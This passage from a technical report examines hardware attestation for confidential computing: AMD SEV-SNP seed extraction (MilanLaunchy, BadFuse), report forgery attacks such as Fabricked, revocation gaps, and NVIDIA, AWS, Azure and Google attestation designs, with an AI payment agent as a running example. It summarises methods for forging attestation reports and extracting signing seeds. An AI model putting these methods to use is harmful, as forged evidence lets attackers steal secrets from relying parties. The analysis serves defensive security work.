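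Real version numbers run from 0 to 255, and version 255 uses the root seed. According to Shen and Qin, a Milan chip has three of these hash chains, for the secure processor's bootloader, the SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode. Each chain after the first starts from the result of the one before it.

### The static key and the voltage attack

AMD's first two EPYC generations had earlier forms of SEV and signed reports with a static key. The reports listed the firmware version, but the key didn't depend on it. Shen and Qin recount that in 2019 Robert Buhren and colleagues showed that an attacker could install old firmware, run their own code on the secure processor, extract the key and forge reports for any firmware version. Updating the firmware didn't help, because the chip kept the same key. AMD introduced the VCEK with SEV-SNP to solve this problem.

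In 2021 Buhren and other colleagues extracted the seed from which the new keys are derived. They disturbed the chip's supply voltage during start-up, which made it accept firmware AMD had not signed. They had set the firmware's version number to the highest possible value, so the chip gave it the unhashed seed. Tom's Hardware's *Another AMD Zen 'Secure Encrypted Virtualization' Vulnerability Demonstrated by Researchers* reported that the attack needed physical access and worked on AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 3 designs.

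Milan is a Zen 3 chip, so a skilled attacker with an open server has been able to extract its seeds since 2021. AMD treats physical attacks such as this one and TEE.fail as out of scope, but that exclusion does not cover software-only attacks.

### Extracting the seed with software

Shen and Qin worked on an EPYC 7413, a Milan chip, in a standard Tyan server board. Their attacker controls all of the host's software and can replace the firmware in the board's flash memory. An administrator can replace this firmware remotely through the management controller found on most server boards. AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor and the host's BIOS as hostile, so SEV-SNP was supposed to withstand an attacker with this access.

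MilanLaunchy, one of the attack's two parts, lets the attacker run their own code on the secure processor by exploiting a weakness in how Milan decrypts its firmware. AMD acknowledged the weakness in 2021 without giving technical details. MilanLaunchy depends on a decryption key that is identical in all Milan chips, so someone who obtains it once can use it against any of them. Preparing the attack takes a few minutes of computation on average, and the server starts its operating system normally afterwards.

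BadFuse then recovers the seed. AMD had blocked the firmware from reading the seed's fuses after start-up, and Shen and Qin confirmed that this block works. But the firmware could still write to the fuses, and they found two independent ways to use those writes to recover the seed, neither of which requires laboratory equipment. They have published the source code for the complete attack, so others don't need to repeat the reverse engineering.

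Once attackers have copied the seed, they can use any computer to fetch the chip's certificate from AMD for whichever version they want to claim, compute the matching key and sign a report for software that never ran in a TEE. The holder of a stolen Intel PCK can also forge reports without the original chip.

### AMD's reply and what remains in dispute

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD first set 24 February as the publication date, then asked for a delay until 12 May because the flaw also affected some of its Threadripper PRO workstation chips. The researchers reported BadFuse on 8 April.

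AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May as bulletin AMD-SB-3045, describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is "not possible on modern firmware", starting with release MilanPI 1.0.0.3. The bulletin does not mention BadFuse or the extraction of the seed. AMD had responded to the BadFuse report on 29 April, in a message that Shen and Qin reprint in their appendix. An AMD expert saw no need for action because BadFuse first requires MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

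The body of the paper contains the counter-argument to AMD's message, although no rebuttal follows the message itself. The faulty start-up code is part of the silicon, so AMD cannot change it. Milan also has no mechanism to stop it loading an old bootloader. An attacker can therefore put the old firmware back on an up-to-date server and run MilanLaunchy there.

Shen and Qin agree that AMD's 2021 update worked against MilanLaunchy when that attack was used on its own. AMD raised the bootloader's version number, so an attacker who returned to the old firmware received only the old version's key. In the toy example, the attacker would get only the version 0 key. BadFuse removes this limit because it lets an attacker running the old firmware extract the root seed.

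AMD does not deny in its reply that the extraction works, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether the 2021 update is still sufficient. The update is not sufficient for a relying party. AMD's bulletin is correct about a server that runs current firmware, but the attacker chooses the firmware and can put any version in the forged report. AMD created versioned keys to protect against an attacker who has broken old firmware, so BadFuse's reliance on old firmware is a weak reason to dismiss it. An operator can protect a server's seed by keeping its firmware current and guarding its flash memory, but a relying party can't tell from a report whether the operator has done so.

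Shen and Qin tested only one Milan model, and they could not determine whether AMD omitted write protection for the fuses or included it but left it off. If the protection exists, AMD might be able to turn it on in servers whose operators cooperate, but an attacker would not apply that update to their own chip. The researchers consider the Zen 4 and Zen 5 designs safe from MilanLaunchy because AMD added another check on decrypted firmware, but they did not test BadFuse on those designs.

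That gap became more important in August 2026. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) thanks Shen for reporting another way to run code on the secure processor, on all generations from Milan to Turin. The attack requires physical access, and AMD released fixes although it considers the attack out of scope. The bulletin does not discuss whether such code could reach the seeds of the newer chips. It notes that the Milan fix left the bootloader's version number unchanged. Fixed and unfixed Milan bootloaders therefore receive the same secret, so the hash chain cannot distinguish them.

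### Fabricked and other attacks that an update can fix

An attacker can forge a report without stealing the key. *FABRICKED*, an attack by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde from ETH Zurich made public in April 2026, got AMD's secure processor to sign false reports with a key that stayed in the chip. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware, but not physical access.

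The start-up firmware configures how data travels between the parts of an EPYC chip. The researchers changed this routing to divert the secure processor's writes while it was setting up the table that records who may access each page of memory. The set-up appeared to succeed, but the table kept the contents the attacker had given it. The attacker could then overwrite a virtual machine's stored measurement with that of approved software and get the secure processor to sign it, which worked every time.

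In the payment example, this would let a hostile host run its own program under the agent's measurement and collect the password. The host could also wait until the company had sent the password to the real agent, then read it from the agent's memory. Schlüter and colleagues switched on a debugging mode in a confidential machine that had already passed attestation, which let the host read and change the machine's memory. This took 1.59 milliseconds on average, and the machine could not detect it.

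The researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. AMD released fixes to server makers that winter and published a bulletin, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), on 14 April. Schlüter and colleagues could test only a Zen 5 chip, and AMD's description likewise mentions "some Zen 5-based products", but the bulletin lists fixes for older generations too. It also gives the minimum SEV firmware version that a relying party should require.

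| Processors | Minimum SEV firmware version | Fix released to server makers |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Milan) | 29, with a further mitigation bit set | 2 December 2025 |
| EPYC 8004 (Siena) and 9004 (Genoa) | 28 | 15 December 2025 |
| EPYC 9005 (Turin) | 5 | 26 November 2025 |

These minimums work because of the hash chain. An attacker can put vulnerable firmware back on the server and repeat Fabricked, but the secure processor will then sign with the old version's key, and a relying party that requires the new version will reject the report. The protection fails on Milan against anyone who has the chip's root seed, because they can compute the key for any version, including version 29.

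AMD repairs most flaws in this way. A February bulletin (AMD, 2026) shows Milan's SEV firmware at version 26 in May 2025 and version 27 in July, so the Fabricked fix was at least the third increase within a year that mattered to relying parties. One flaw covered by the bulletin had let a privileged attacker downgrade the firmware. Google researchers found a separate microcode flaw, for which AMD also provided a fix that a confidential machine can confirm from its attestation report.

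Such a repair protects a relying party only once the fix is available and the party knows which version to demand, and neither is guaranteed. The ETH Zurich group has since forged reports with two more software attacks, which it presents on its XCA website. In *Mior* (2026), the attacker again corrupts the chip's internal routing. In BreakFAST, the attacker misuses the secure processor's privileges to switch off a memory protection. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, AMD's SEV firmware against Mior dates from 12 August 2026, but AMD planned to give server makers the full platform firmware only in December, a month after the attack became public.

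ETH Zurich researchers reported two related flaws, which AMD fixed in the same firmware packages that repaired Fabricked, according to a May bulletin (AMD, 2026). On 24 September AMD removed the version values from the bulletin without giving a reason. A relying party that requires the minimum versions for Fabricked may also be protected against these flaws, but it can no longer confirm this from the bulletin.

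### Whether AMD revokes individual chips

Intel was able to revoke the certificate of the platform behind the TEE.fail bot. AMD also publishes revocation lists, one for each product line, and enclaive's *AMD SEV* says that AMD uses them to revoke VCEKs and VLEKs after a compromise. AMD's own specification makes this doubtful for a single chip.

AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero, so a revocation list entry could not identify a single chip. The service also keeps no copies of the certificates it issues. Only the root key has permission to sign revocation lists, not the intermediate key that issues VCEK certificates. This arrangement suits revoking an intermediate key, which would invalidate every chip in the product line at once.

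AMD very probably does not revoke individual chip certificates. The specification contains no workable way to revoke a single chip, though it does not explicitly rule this out.

AMD could take the cruder step of refusing to create more certificates for a chip whose seed it knew was stolen, since its service creates them on request. Verifiers that fetch a fresh certificate for each check would then reject the chip, but those that accept saved certificates would not. A thief could save certificates for many versions in advance, each valid for seven years. The specification doesn't describe such refusals, and AMD would first need to learn which chip the thief had used.

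### What a relying party can do about a leaked seed

The safest response is to refuse Milan chips. AMD has a separate root certificate for each chip generation, so a verifier can do this by removing the Milan root. It will then reject every Milan report, whether the server signed it with a VCEK or a VLEK. However, the relying party will also turn away honest operators, who will have to move their agents to newer hardware.

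A relying party that cannot do this can accept only those Milan chips on a list it trusts. Suppose the software firm in the payment example had rented a Milan server. An attacker could buy a used Milan chip, extract its seed and forge a report with the agent's measurement and the newest firmware version. The company would then send the attacker the password unless it checked the report against a list of the cloud provider's chip IDs. The report would fail that check because its signature verifies only under the certificate of the attacker's chip, which is not on the list.

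The list usually comes from the provider and doesn't protect against that provider's staff. An administrator who can rewrite a listed server's firmware could extract its seed without entering the data centre. A previous owner could also have copied the seed before the provider bought the chip. Unlike an Intel multi-package server, a Milan chip has no official way to replace the secret behind its signing key. The list also works only with reports signed with a VCEK, since a VLEK certificate contains no chip ID to compare.

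The remaining choice is to wait for AMD to withdraw the Milan certificates. AMD could do so by revoking the intermediate keys, which would disable attestation on every Milan server in use. It could then certify the uncompromised chips again under a new key, but it could not tell them from chips whose seeds someone had secretly copied. AMD announced no withdrawal in its May bulletin and proposed none in its reply to Shen and Qin.

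## NVIDIA: GPU attestation that calls the maker's servers

NVIDIA's standard software for checking a GPU contacts NVIDIA during the check, whereas a verifier that has saved the right certificates can check an AMD report without contacting AMD. The NVIDIA software downloads the measurements that genuine software should produce and looks up whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates involved. NVIDIA can therefore change the outcome long after it has sold the chip, and a broken network connection can prevent the check.

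### What the GPU measures and signs

In the payment example, the GPU's driver inside the agent's virtual machine passes the company's nonce to a small processor on the GPU, which returns the signed measurements. The verifier checks the certificates and the signature, then compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.

Some of those reference values are for the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU, and others are for the driver. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference values says the measurements also cover the hardware's configuration, its state after start-up and while running, and some signed proprietary data that NVIDIA calls opaque.

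In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a developer reported that the check still passed after they loaded a modified kernel driver, the part of the driver that runs in the core of the operating system. A reply explained that the driver measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly.

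This matters because the kernel driver sets up the encrypted session between the CPU and the GPU. A tampered driver could leak the session's keys, exposing everything the agent's model reads and writes, while the GPU still passes attestation. The company can detect this only by checking in the CPU's evidence that the measured virtual machine contains an unmodified driver. The GPU's report also doesn't show which computer the GPU is attached to, a gap that TEE.fail exploited.

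### The four services behind a check

NVIDIA runs a certificate system for its hardware, called NVIDIA Device Identity Services. A verifier doesn't need to contact it for each check because NVIDIA's verification software includes the root certificate for GPUs.

The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service hosts the reference values as signed files, with separate manifests for each driver or VBIOS version. An IETF description from April 2025 shows that anyone could download them without an account. The responses did not specify how long to keep a copy, so each verifier had to set its own limit. As with a signed revocation list, a copy from any source is safe to use while the signing certificate is valid.

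The OCSP service has covered certificates for both the GPUs and the manifests since it opened in July 2023, according to NVIDIA's *Releases* for the service. NVIDIA can therefore use it to revoke trust in either a single GPU or a software version.

In a sample answer from the service's documentation, the certificate for the key that signs these answers was valid for three years, and NVIDIA had marked it so that verifiers need not check whether it had been revoked. Someone who stole the key could therefore have declared any certificate from the same authority "good" until October 2026.

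The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) consults the other services and issues the signed verdict. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS says the service runs in an attested enclave in the cloud. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists a failure to download a "Nitro Attestation Document" among the service's error codes. Nitro is Amazon's technology for isolating virtual machines, so the enclave very probably runs on Amazon's cloud. If so, a company that relies on NVIDIA's verdict also relies on Amazon.

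### Three ways to run the check

NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* offers customers three arrangements, which differ in how much of the work NVIDIA does.

| | Run by NVIDIA | Hybrid | Run by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compares the measurements | NVIDIA, through NRAS | The customer | The customer |
| Source of reference values | NVIDIA's RIM service | NVIDIA's RIM service or a saved copy | The customer's cache of NVIDIA's manifests |
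| Source of certificate status | NVIDIA's OCSP service | NVIDIA's OCSP service | The customer's cache of NVIDIA's answers |
| Access to NVIDIA | Needed for each verdict | Needed for data the verifier hasn't saved | Needed to refresh the cache |

NVIDIA recommends the first arrangement for most production use and calls it the most secure in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. One argument for it is that an attacker who has broken into the customer's systems cannot alter reference values stored elsewhere. But the customer then depends on NVIDIA for every part of the GPU check. Some customers get this arrangement without choosing it, because the open-source verifier Trustee sends GPU evidence to NRAS by default, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a guide to running confidential workloads on clusters.

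The hybrid arrangement moves only the comparison to the customer's verifier. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that this verifier still calls the RIM and OCSP services. Intel Trust Authority, Intel's paid verification service, now has a hybrid option. Intel says this option removes the call to NVIDIA for a verdict but still depends on NVIDIA for manifests and certificate status.

In the third arrangement, the customer runs Trust Outpost, software that saves manifests and OCSP answers on the customer's premises. NVIDIA offers it to organisations that have an agreement with the company, according to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)* also lists as requirements a subscription and a key that identifies the software to NVIDIA's services. Trust Outpost reduces how often the customer has to contact NVIDIA, but it cannot create manifests or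 OCSP answers itself.

### Attestation without internet access

One user tried to attest an H200 GPU and an Intel TDX server on a network with no internet access. The user chose the local verifier, but the check failed because the OCSP request timed out. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* calls local attestation ideal for isolated networks, but its page on the local verifier lists two online services among the components.

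NVIDIA's software development kit can solve part of this problem. NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* explains how to store manifests on a local disk. OCSP responses are harder to store because they expire. According to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*, the kit's cache never keeps a response past the time the next one is due.

A strict policy can also rule out saved OCSP answers that haven't expired. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes a field in the verdict that records whether the OCSP answer contains the nonce from the verifier's request. A saved answer cannot contain a nonce that the verifier chose later, so a relying party that requires a match needs a live connection.

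Staff could also check the evidence on a connected computer outside the isolated network. NVIDIA's *Command Reference* shows that the verification tool can read GPU evidence from a file and use a chosen nonce, so staff could carry a nonce in and bring the signed report out. This would work when someone installs a server, but not for an agent that needs a new verdict every few minutes.

NVIDIA now offers offline operation, but only while the saved responses remain valid. Manifests can stay on disk for a long time. For certificate status, NVIDIA recommends Trust Outpost, which someone must still supply with new responses from NVIDIA. A network that never receives any must eventually stop attesting its GPUs or accept expired responses.

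### The API-key deadline of August 2025

In 2025 NVIDIA announced that its RIM, OCSP and remote attestation services would require an API key from 15 August. An API key is a secret code that identifies the customer's account with each request. NVIDIA cited reliability and security as its reasons. In the same notice, NVIDIA also warned that it would slow down requests without a key after that date, which suggests that the services would still accept them.

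NVIDIA had begun to prepare months earlier. Its *Releases* for NRAS shows that a January 2025 version checked for authorisation but processed every request whatever the result. On 5 August, ten days before the deadline, NVIDIA made an incompatible change to the format in which software must send the key, so customers who had set up their keys early had to update again.

Only the milder half of the notice came true. In June 2026, ten months after the deadline, Intel still described the key as optional but warned that without one, NVIDIA may limit requests and does not guarantee that the service will be available. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* also calls the key optional for now and says that production users will need one in the future, but gives no date.

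A slow response from NVIDIA's service can be as bad for an agent as a refusal. Intel notes that the nonce may expire before the service completes the check, and the agent then has to start again.

Mandatory keys would create a new way for attestation to fail. One key covers all three services, according to NVIDIA's *Authentication Key Generation*, and the customer chooses its expiry date when creating it. If the key expired or NVIDIA withdrew it, the customer would lose new verdicts, manifests and status answers at the same time. Running Trust Outpost would not prevent this, because it uses the same key.

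### What the licence permits and what NVIDIA collects

NVIDIA's current licence terms, last modified on 4 September (NVIDIA, 2026), require a paid licence for commercial use of its confidential computing software and services. Development is free, but a firm must buy the licence before it offers a product to customers. In the payment example, the software firm would need the licence and the company would be its end user. NVIDIA's service-level agreement, which commits it to a standard of performance for the services, applies only to customers with a commercial licence.

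The terms also require a firm that caches NVIDIA's output for its customers to publish how often it does so, warn them that NVIDIA may update the data more frequently, and tell them promptly if NVIDIA revokes something. The firm may not prevent its customers from using NVIDIA's services directly, so the company can ask NVIDIA itself if it doubts what the software firm has passed on.

Earlier terms for a free research service were stricter in one respect, because users needed NVIDIA's written permission to use the service's output to develop competing products (NVIDIA, 2025). A rival chip maker therefore could not have used the service to test its own verifier against NVIDIA's without that permission.

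According to its privacy notices, NVIDIA collects IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU, and uses them to run the service, keep it secure and troubleshoot problems. It deletes the data when it no longer needs them, but the notices set no fixed period. The 2026 terms add service metadata, attestation data and usage data from the verification software. They also mention the GPU's "device unique identity key pair". Read literally, that would include the private key, which should never leave the chip. The phrase is probably careless drafting, since a verifier needs only the public key.

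If an agent business sends regular checks from one address, NVIDIA could use these data to tell roughly how many GPUs the business runs, when it adds more and how often its agents attest. Customers with a commercial licence must also keep usage records until three years after the subscription ends, and NVIDIA may audit them.

### When NVIDIA withdraws a driver or firmware version

NVIDIA can withdraw a driver or VBIOS version by revoking the signing certificate for its manifest. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, users can then no longer use that version and must switch to another. If NVIDIA has revoked the GPU's own certificate, the guide recommends replacing the device. The GPU may still compute as before, but verifiers that follow NVIDIA's rules will reject it.

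Changing the driver also affects the CPU's half of the attestation. If the driver is part of the measured virtual machine image, a new driver changes the image's hash. The software firm has to build a new image and publish its measurements, and the company has to approve them. Otherwise the agent will fail the CPU check even though it passes the GPU check.

The guide lists no released driver that NVIDIA has revoked, but NVIDIA has used revocation to mark pre-release drivers by giving their manifest certificates the status "certificate hold". NRAS passed these drivers until its version of 5 December 2024, which began rejecting them unless the customer explicitly allowed them. The new rule was reasonable, but it shows that NVIDIA can make a GPU that used to pass attestation fail by changing only its own server.

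A different problem forced some customers to change drivers even though NVIDIA had revoked nothing. NVIDIA repairs certain Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, by permanently disabling faulty memory channels. The repair changes the GPU's measurements, and five driver versions did not recognise the new values as legitimate. Genuine GPUs could therefore fail attestation until their owners upgraded to driver 550.127.05 or later. NVIDIA suggested that customers refer to its advisory when explaining the failures to their security teams. An agent that checks other agents automatically has no such team to consult, and it cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether a GPU has been repaired or tampered with.

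Drivers can also lose their valid status when a certificate expires. In Intel's sample verdict, the certificate for the driver's manifest expires on 8 December 2027 and the one for the VBIOS on 17 October 2027. The edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* that covers both of its software kits tells users to move to a newer version when a manifest certificate expires. Unless NVIDIA signs the old manifest again, a driver with no known flaw will stop passing on the expiry date.

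### An outage, hour by hour

NVIDIA's sample OCSP response was valid for exactly 24 hours, from 05:56 on 11 September 2024. It was for a certificate for reference values, so the following example assumes that responses about GPUs are valid for the same length of time.

Suppose the company's verifier saves a new set of answers at 06:00 on Monday. At 07:00, NVIDIA revokes the certificate of a GPU whose key was stolen. The OCSP service fails at 18:00 and returns 36 hours later, at 06:00 on Wednesday. The result depends on which answers the verifier accepts.

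| The verifier's rule | How long all checks stop | How long the revoked GPU still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Request a new answer for every check | 36 hours | It fails at once |
| Use a saved answer until it expires | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| Use a saved answer for up to three days after it expires | They continue | 47 hours |

The cache in NVIDIA's kit follows the middle rule. When the saved answers expire at 06:00 on Tuesday, the verifier can no longer approve any agent that uses an NVIDIA GPU, even if its operator is honest. If verdicts last five minutes, as in Intel's sample, every agent that needs a current verdict will have stopped by about 06:05. An agent that already has the payment password can keep using it unless the payment system requires a new verdict before each transaction.

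Under the most lenient rule, the agents and the thief can both keep working, and the revoked GPU passes for a day longer than it would have without the outage. If the service stayed down, the delay could reach four days. The thief may also be able to cause the outage by blocking the verifier's traffic to NVIDIA. A verifier that accepts old responses with no time limit would then never receive the revocation.

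Whether the company should accept expired answers depends on what the agent could do with a false approval. It should refuse them before releasing a password that lets the agent move money, because it can make a delayed payment later but may not recover stolen money. For an agent that only summarises public documents, a short grace period would usually do less harm than a day without service.

The company can also make outages less damaging without accepting expired answers. If its verifier requests new answers every hour and keeps the last valid set when a request fails, it will normally hold answers with at least 23 hours left. In the example, the stoppage would shrink from 24 hours to about 13. The verifier would also learn of the Monday revocation within an hour, if NVIDIA issues a new answer for each request.

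### Other accelerators

A customer who wants to avoid NVIDIA's services needs an accelerator that can sign evidence about itself. The accelerator's maker also has to publish certificates and reference values, and the customer needs a verifier that can read them.

In 2026, at least one major verification service had little support for alternatives to NVIDIA's GPUs. Intel's guide to GPU attestation, dated June, lists only NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations as validated, even though Intel makes AI accelerators itself. The guide covers only Intel's own service, so other verifiers may support other accelerators.

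Google and Amazon also design AI chips, but they mainly offer them through their own clouds. A customer who rented one would be trusting a firm that also runs the server, instead of NVIDIA. Another maker's accelerator might have the same restrictions, so a buyer should find out whether its status responses work offline, how long they stay valid and whether checking them requires an account or a paid licence.

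Some agents can run their model on the CPU inside the confidential virtual machine, in which case the company needs no evidence from a GPU. This limits the agent to models that a CPU can run fast enough, and Intel says that demanding AI work needs a GPU for acceptable performance.

The software firm could instead keep the password and the payment code on the processor and use the GPU only for the model. A compromised GPU could not read the password unless the agent included it in the text sent to the model. But the GPU could still alter the model's answers to make the agent pay the wrong person. To prevent that, the payment code would have to enforce its own limits, such as a list of approved recipients, regardless of the model's output.

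## AWS, Microsoft and Google as certifiers of their own machines

In the payment example, Google runs the server, while Intel and NVIDIA sign the evidence. Google passes on the chip makers' evidence unchanged, but it writes the firmware that the evidence measures. Amazon Web Services (AWS), by contrast, signs the evidence about its own Nitro machines. On Microsoft's Azure, Intel's or AMD's signature covers a layer of Microsoft software, which then reports on the customer's system.

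### AWS: one signature from the firm that runs the server

Nitro consists of the custom cards, security chips and small hypervisor beneath the virtual machines, or instances, that AWS rents out. Wilson (2026), a vice president at Amazon, says in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that nobody, including AWS's own staff, can log in to Nitro servers or read an instance's memory.

Customers can attest Nitro Enclaves and whole Nitro instances. A Nitro Enclave is an isolated virtual machine inside a customer's instance, and AWS defines six measurements for it, including a hash of the enclave's image file. Customers have been able to attest whole instances, including those with GPUs or other AI chips, since September 2025 (AWS, 2025).

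AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* describes how to check an enclave. The enclave asks the hypervisor for a document containing its measurements, the time and, optionally, a nonce and a public key. AWS's signing system signs the document, which also includes the certificates linking the signature to an AWS root certificate. A company checking the enclave would install that root certificate once, confirm that every certificate is in date, verify the signature and compare the measurements with the ones it expects.

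AWS doesn't need a table of TCB versions or a status server, and it instructs customers to turn off revocation checking. Customers can therefore verify an attestation without connecting to AWS, whereas NVIDIA's standard check calls NVIDIA's servers. However, a stolen signing key remains usable until its certificate expires. The root certificate is valid for 30 years, so the damage would depend on how soon the certificates below it expire.

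*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at Ritual, calls AWS's design the cleanest of the three clouds' because one signature covers both the measured software and AWS's role in running the machine. A program on a blockchain can check both in one step, but this takes about 63 million units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work, compared with 4 to 5 million for an Intel quote. Ritual also found that busy services slow down badly in an enclave because all network traffic passes through the surrounding instance. An agent that exchanges a lot of data with outside tools could slow down for the same reason.

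Nitro attestation is simple because it relies on a single authority. AWS treats its own hypervisor as the root of trust, and no chip maker's key signs anything. According to the Ritual engineer, Nitro is not a hardware TEE, because it lacks the memory encryption and isolation that Intel and AMD build into their processors. Nitro would not stop an AWS insider with physical access.

To attest a whole instance, the software firm builds a special disk image and obtains its reference measurements during the build. The image's boot program contains hashes that stop it from loading any other code, so one measurement can cover everything the instance will run, including the agent, which a TDX quote leaves out by default. The firm can instead let the company check the certificate used to sign the boot program, so that the policy doesn't have to change after every update. But old images signed under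 the same certificate will then pass too, including any with known flaws.

According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the two measurement registers for the earliest boot code, which AWS controls, hold constant values so that AWS can update this code safely. Customers' policies therefore keep working after an update, but the registers would also stay the same if AWS, or someone inside it, installed a malicious version.

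AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* recommends AWS's own key service as a convenient verifier. The service compares the measurements with the customer's policy and encrypts its response with the public key in the attestation document. If the company used this service to protect the payment password, AWS would run the server, sign the evidence, check it and control the key. The company could check the evidence and control the key itself by running its own verifier and key broker.

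AMD also certifies some of the machines that AWS rents out. AWS's *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances* describes instances that produce signed reports showing that they run on genuine AMD hardware. A customer who chooses one of these instances depends on AMD's keys, with the weaknesses that Shen and Qin found in Milan chips.

### What outsiders have checked at AWS

AWS commissioned the security firm NCC Group to assess seven claims about Nitro, including that employees cannot log in to a host and that no administrative tool can reach customers' data. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, found no gap in the design that would undermine the claims. Liguori announced the result for AWS in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*.

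Redford and Kuan's review is decent evidence that AWS designed Nitro to keep its staff out, but it does not establish that the machines in use follow the design. The reviewers relied mainly on interviews with AWS engineers and documents from AWS, and did no hands-on testing. They did not assess the hypervisor's software, the Nitro cards or the physical security of the data centres. They also gave no assurance about later changes to design or policy, whether AWS chose them or was forced to make them.

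AWS has since produced stronger evidence about one component. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes the part of the hypervisor that controls all access to virtual machines' memory, now in use on instances with AWS's Graviton5 processors. AWS has proved mathematically that this code keeps virtual machines' data private and unaltered. The proof, which is 330,000 lines long and has been checked by computer, covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. It assumes that the compiler and the hardware work correctly. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs.

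The company in the payment example could not confirm from an attestation document that its agent's host runs the proved code. The registers that AWS lists measure the instance and its boot process, not the hypervisor beneath the instance. The proof shows that the published design isolates customers, but the company must rely on AWS's statement that a particular server uses that design.

### Azure: Microsoft's software beneath the customer's

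Ordinary operating systems assume that they can trust the host. Microsoft wanted customers to run them in confidential machines with little or no modification, so it wrote a layer called the paravisor to handle the differences. The paravisor runs inside the confidential machine, beneath the customer's operating system. According to *Confidential Computing VMs* in the Linux kernel documentation, on TDX it runs in an outer virtual machine, with the customer's system in another nested inside. On AMD chips it runs at a higher privilege level than the customer's system. A malicious paravisor could therefore access anything the agent holds.

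The paravisor also runs a virtual TPM, a software version of the TPM security chip that records measurements and signs them. Azure's evidence therefore has two parts. According to Microsoft, the Intel or AMD report covers the paravisor and the boot firmware, and the virtual TPM's signed quote covers the customer's operating system.

A verifier has to connect these parts:

1. Intel's or AMD's signature shows that a genuine chip loaded a paravisor with a particular measurement.
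2. The same report includes a hash that covers the public key of the virtual TPM.
3. The virtual TPM uses the matching private key to sign the measurements of the customer's system.

An Intel quote from Azure alone identifies only Microsoft's code. If a malicious paravisor put false values in the virtual TPM's registers, Intel's signature on the quote would still be valid, and the quote would contain no evidence that the values were false. The customer also has to look for its nonce in a separate list, because Azure fills the report's user data field with a hash of that list. The list contains the virtual TPM's keys, some settings and 64 bytes that the customer chooses. The verifier recomputes the hash before trusting the list.

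Microsoft also issues a certificate for the virtual TPM's key. The hardware report has already tied the key to a genuine chip, so the certificate mainly adds Microsoft's statement that the machine is in Azure. Such a statement is useful to Secret, one of the blockchains attacked through their Intel enclaves in 2025, which lets nodes on Azure join without manual approval. Other nodes must be on a list or approved by a vote.

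Outsiders can examine part of the paravisor. Microsoft introduced an open-source version, OpenHCL, with a newer series of TDX machines. But the Ritual engineer found no reproducible build for it. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file, and so an identical measurement. Without a reproducible build, Ritual can read OpenHCL's source but cannot confirm that the measured paravisor came from it.

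Microsoft also runs Microsoft Azure Attestation, the service that evaluates the evidence. According to Microsoft, when an AMD machine starts, the service checks the chip's report and issues a token, which releases the keys that unlock the virtual TPM's stored state. Microsoft's *Azure confidential virtual machines FAQ* calls this process "opaque to the user", although customers can run their own attestation afterwards.

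Azure Attestation checks SGX machines against a security baseline that Azure maintains. Microsoft says this greatly reduces failures caused by invalid or revoked Intel certificates. Honest customers have fewer interruptions, but a relying party that accepts the result may be letting Microsoft decide when Intel's revocation takes effect.

Customers can remove Microsoft from some of these roles. Microsoft's FAQ suggests Intel Trust Authority for firms that want a verdict independent of the cloud operator. Intel checks the virtual TPM's quote with the key named in the TDX quote, and refuses to check it if the TDX quote is missing. Microsoft is also previewing an option for TDX machines that lets customers bring their own disk encryption, key management and attestation. The virtual TPM then loses its state at every restart, so this option suits short-lived work. Under both options, the customer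 still depends on Microsoft's virtual TPM for the evidence.

### Google: standard evidence and firmware that outsiders cannot rebuild

Google's confidential machines have no such layer, so the company can check an Intel quote with ordinary tools. It mainly has to trust Google's boot firmware. Google publishes the firmware as a binary and signs its measurement but keeps the source code private. The firmware is based on a public project, but Google compiles it with its own, different tools, and even the public project's builds are not fully repeatable.

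A talk at FOSDEM (2024), a conference for open-source developers, explained that without reproducible builds, any trusted software supplier can attack its customers by issuing a reference value for a malicious binary. A firm can avoid this by compiling everything itself, but others then have to trust that firm. The company in the payment example faces this problem with both Google's firmware and the agent image that the software firm built.

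*Transparency has value*, an essay on cloud firmware, treats publishing the binary as the bare minimum for transparency. An expert can reverse-engineer a published binary, but few customers have the skill or time to do so. AWS does not allow even this level of inspection for its early boot code.

Even if the firmware is harmless, the host could attack a virtual machine through the ACPI tables it supplies at startup to describe the virtual hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the virtual machine's kernel runs with access to all of the machine's memory, including the encrypted part. The BadAML attack, presented in 2025, uses such programs to read and change a confidential virtual machine's data. The attacker needs control of the host's software but not physical access.

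According to the Ritual engineer, Google delivers these tables through an unmeasured interface and signs no reference values for them. Intel's firmware design can record the tables in RTMR[0], but that helps only if the customer knows which value to expect. CENSUS did not manage to compute that register's value in advance.

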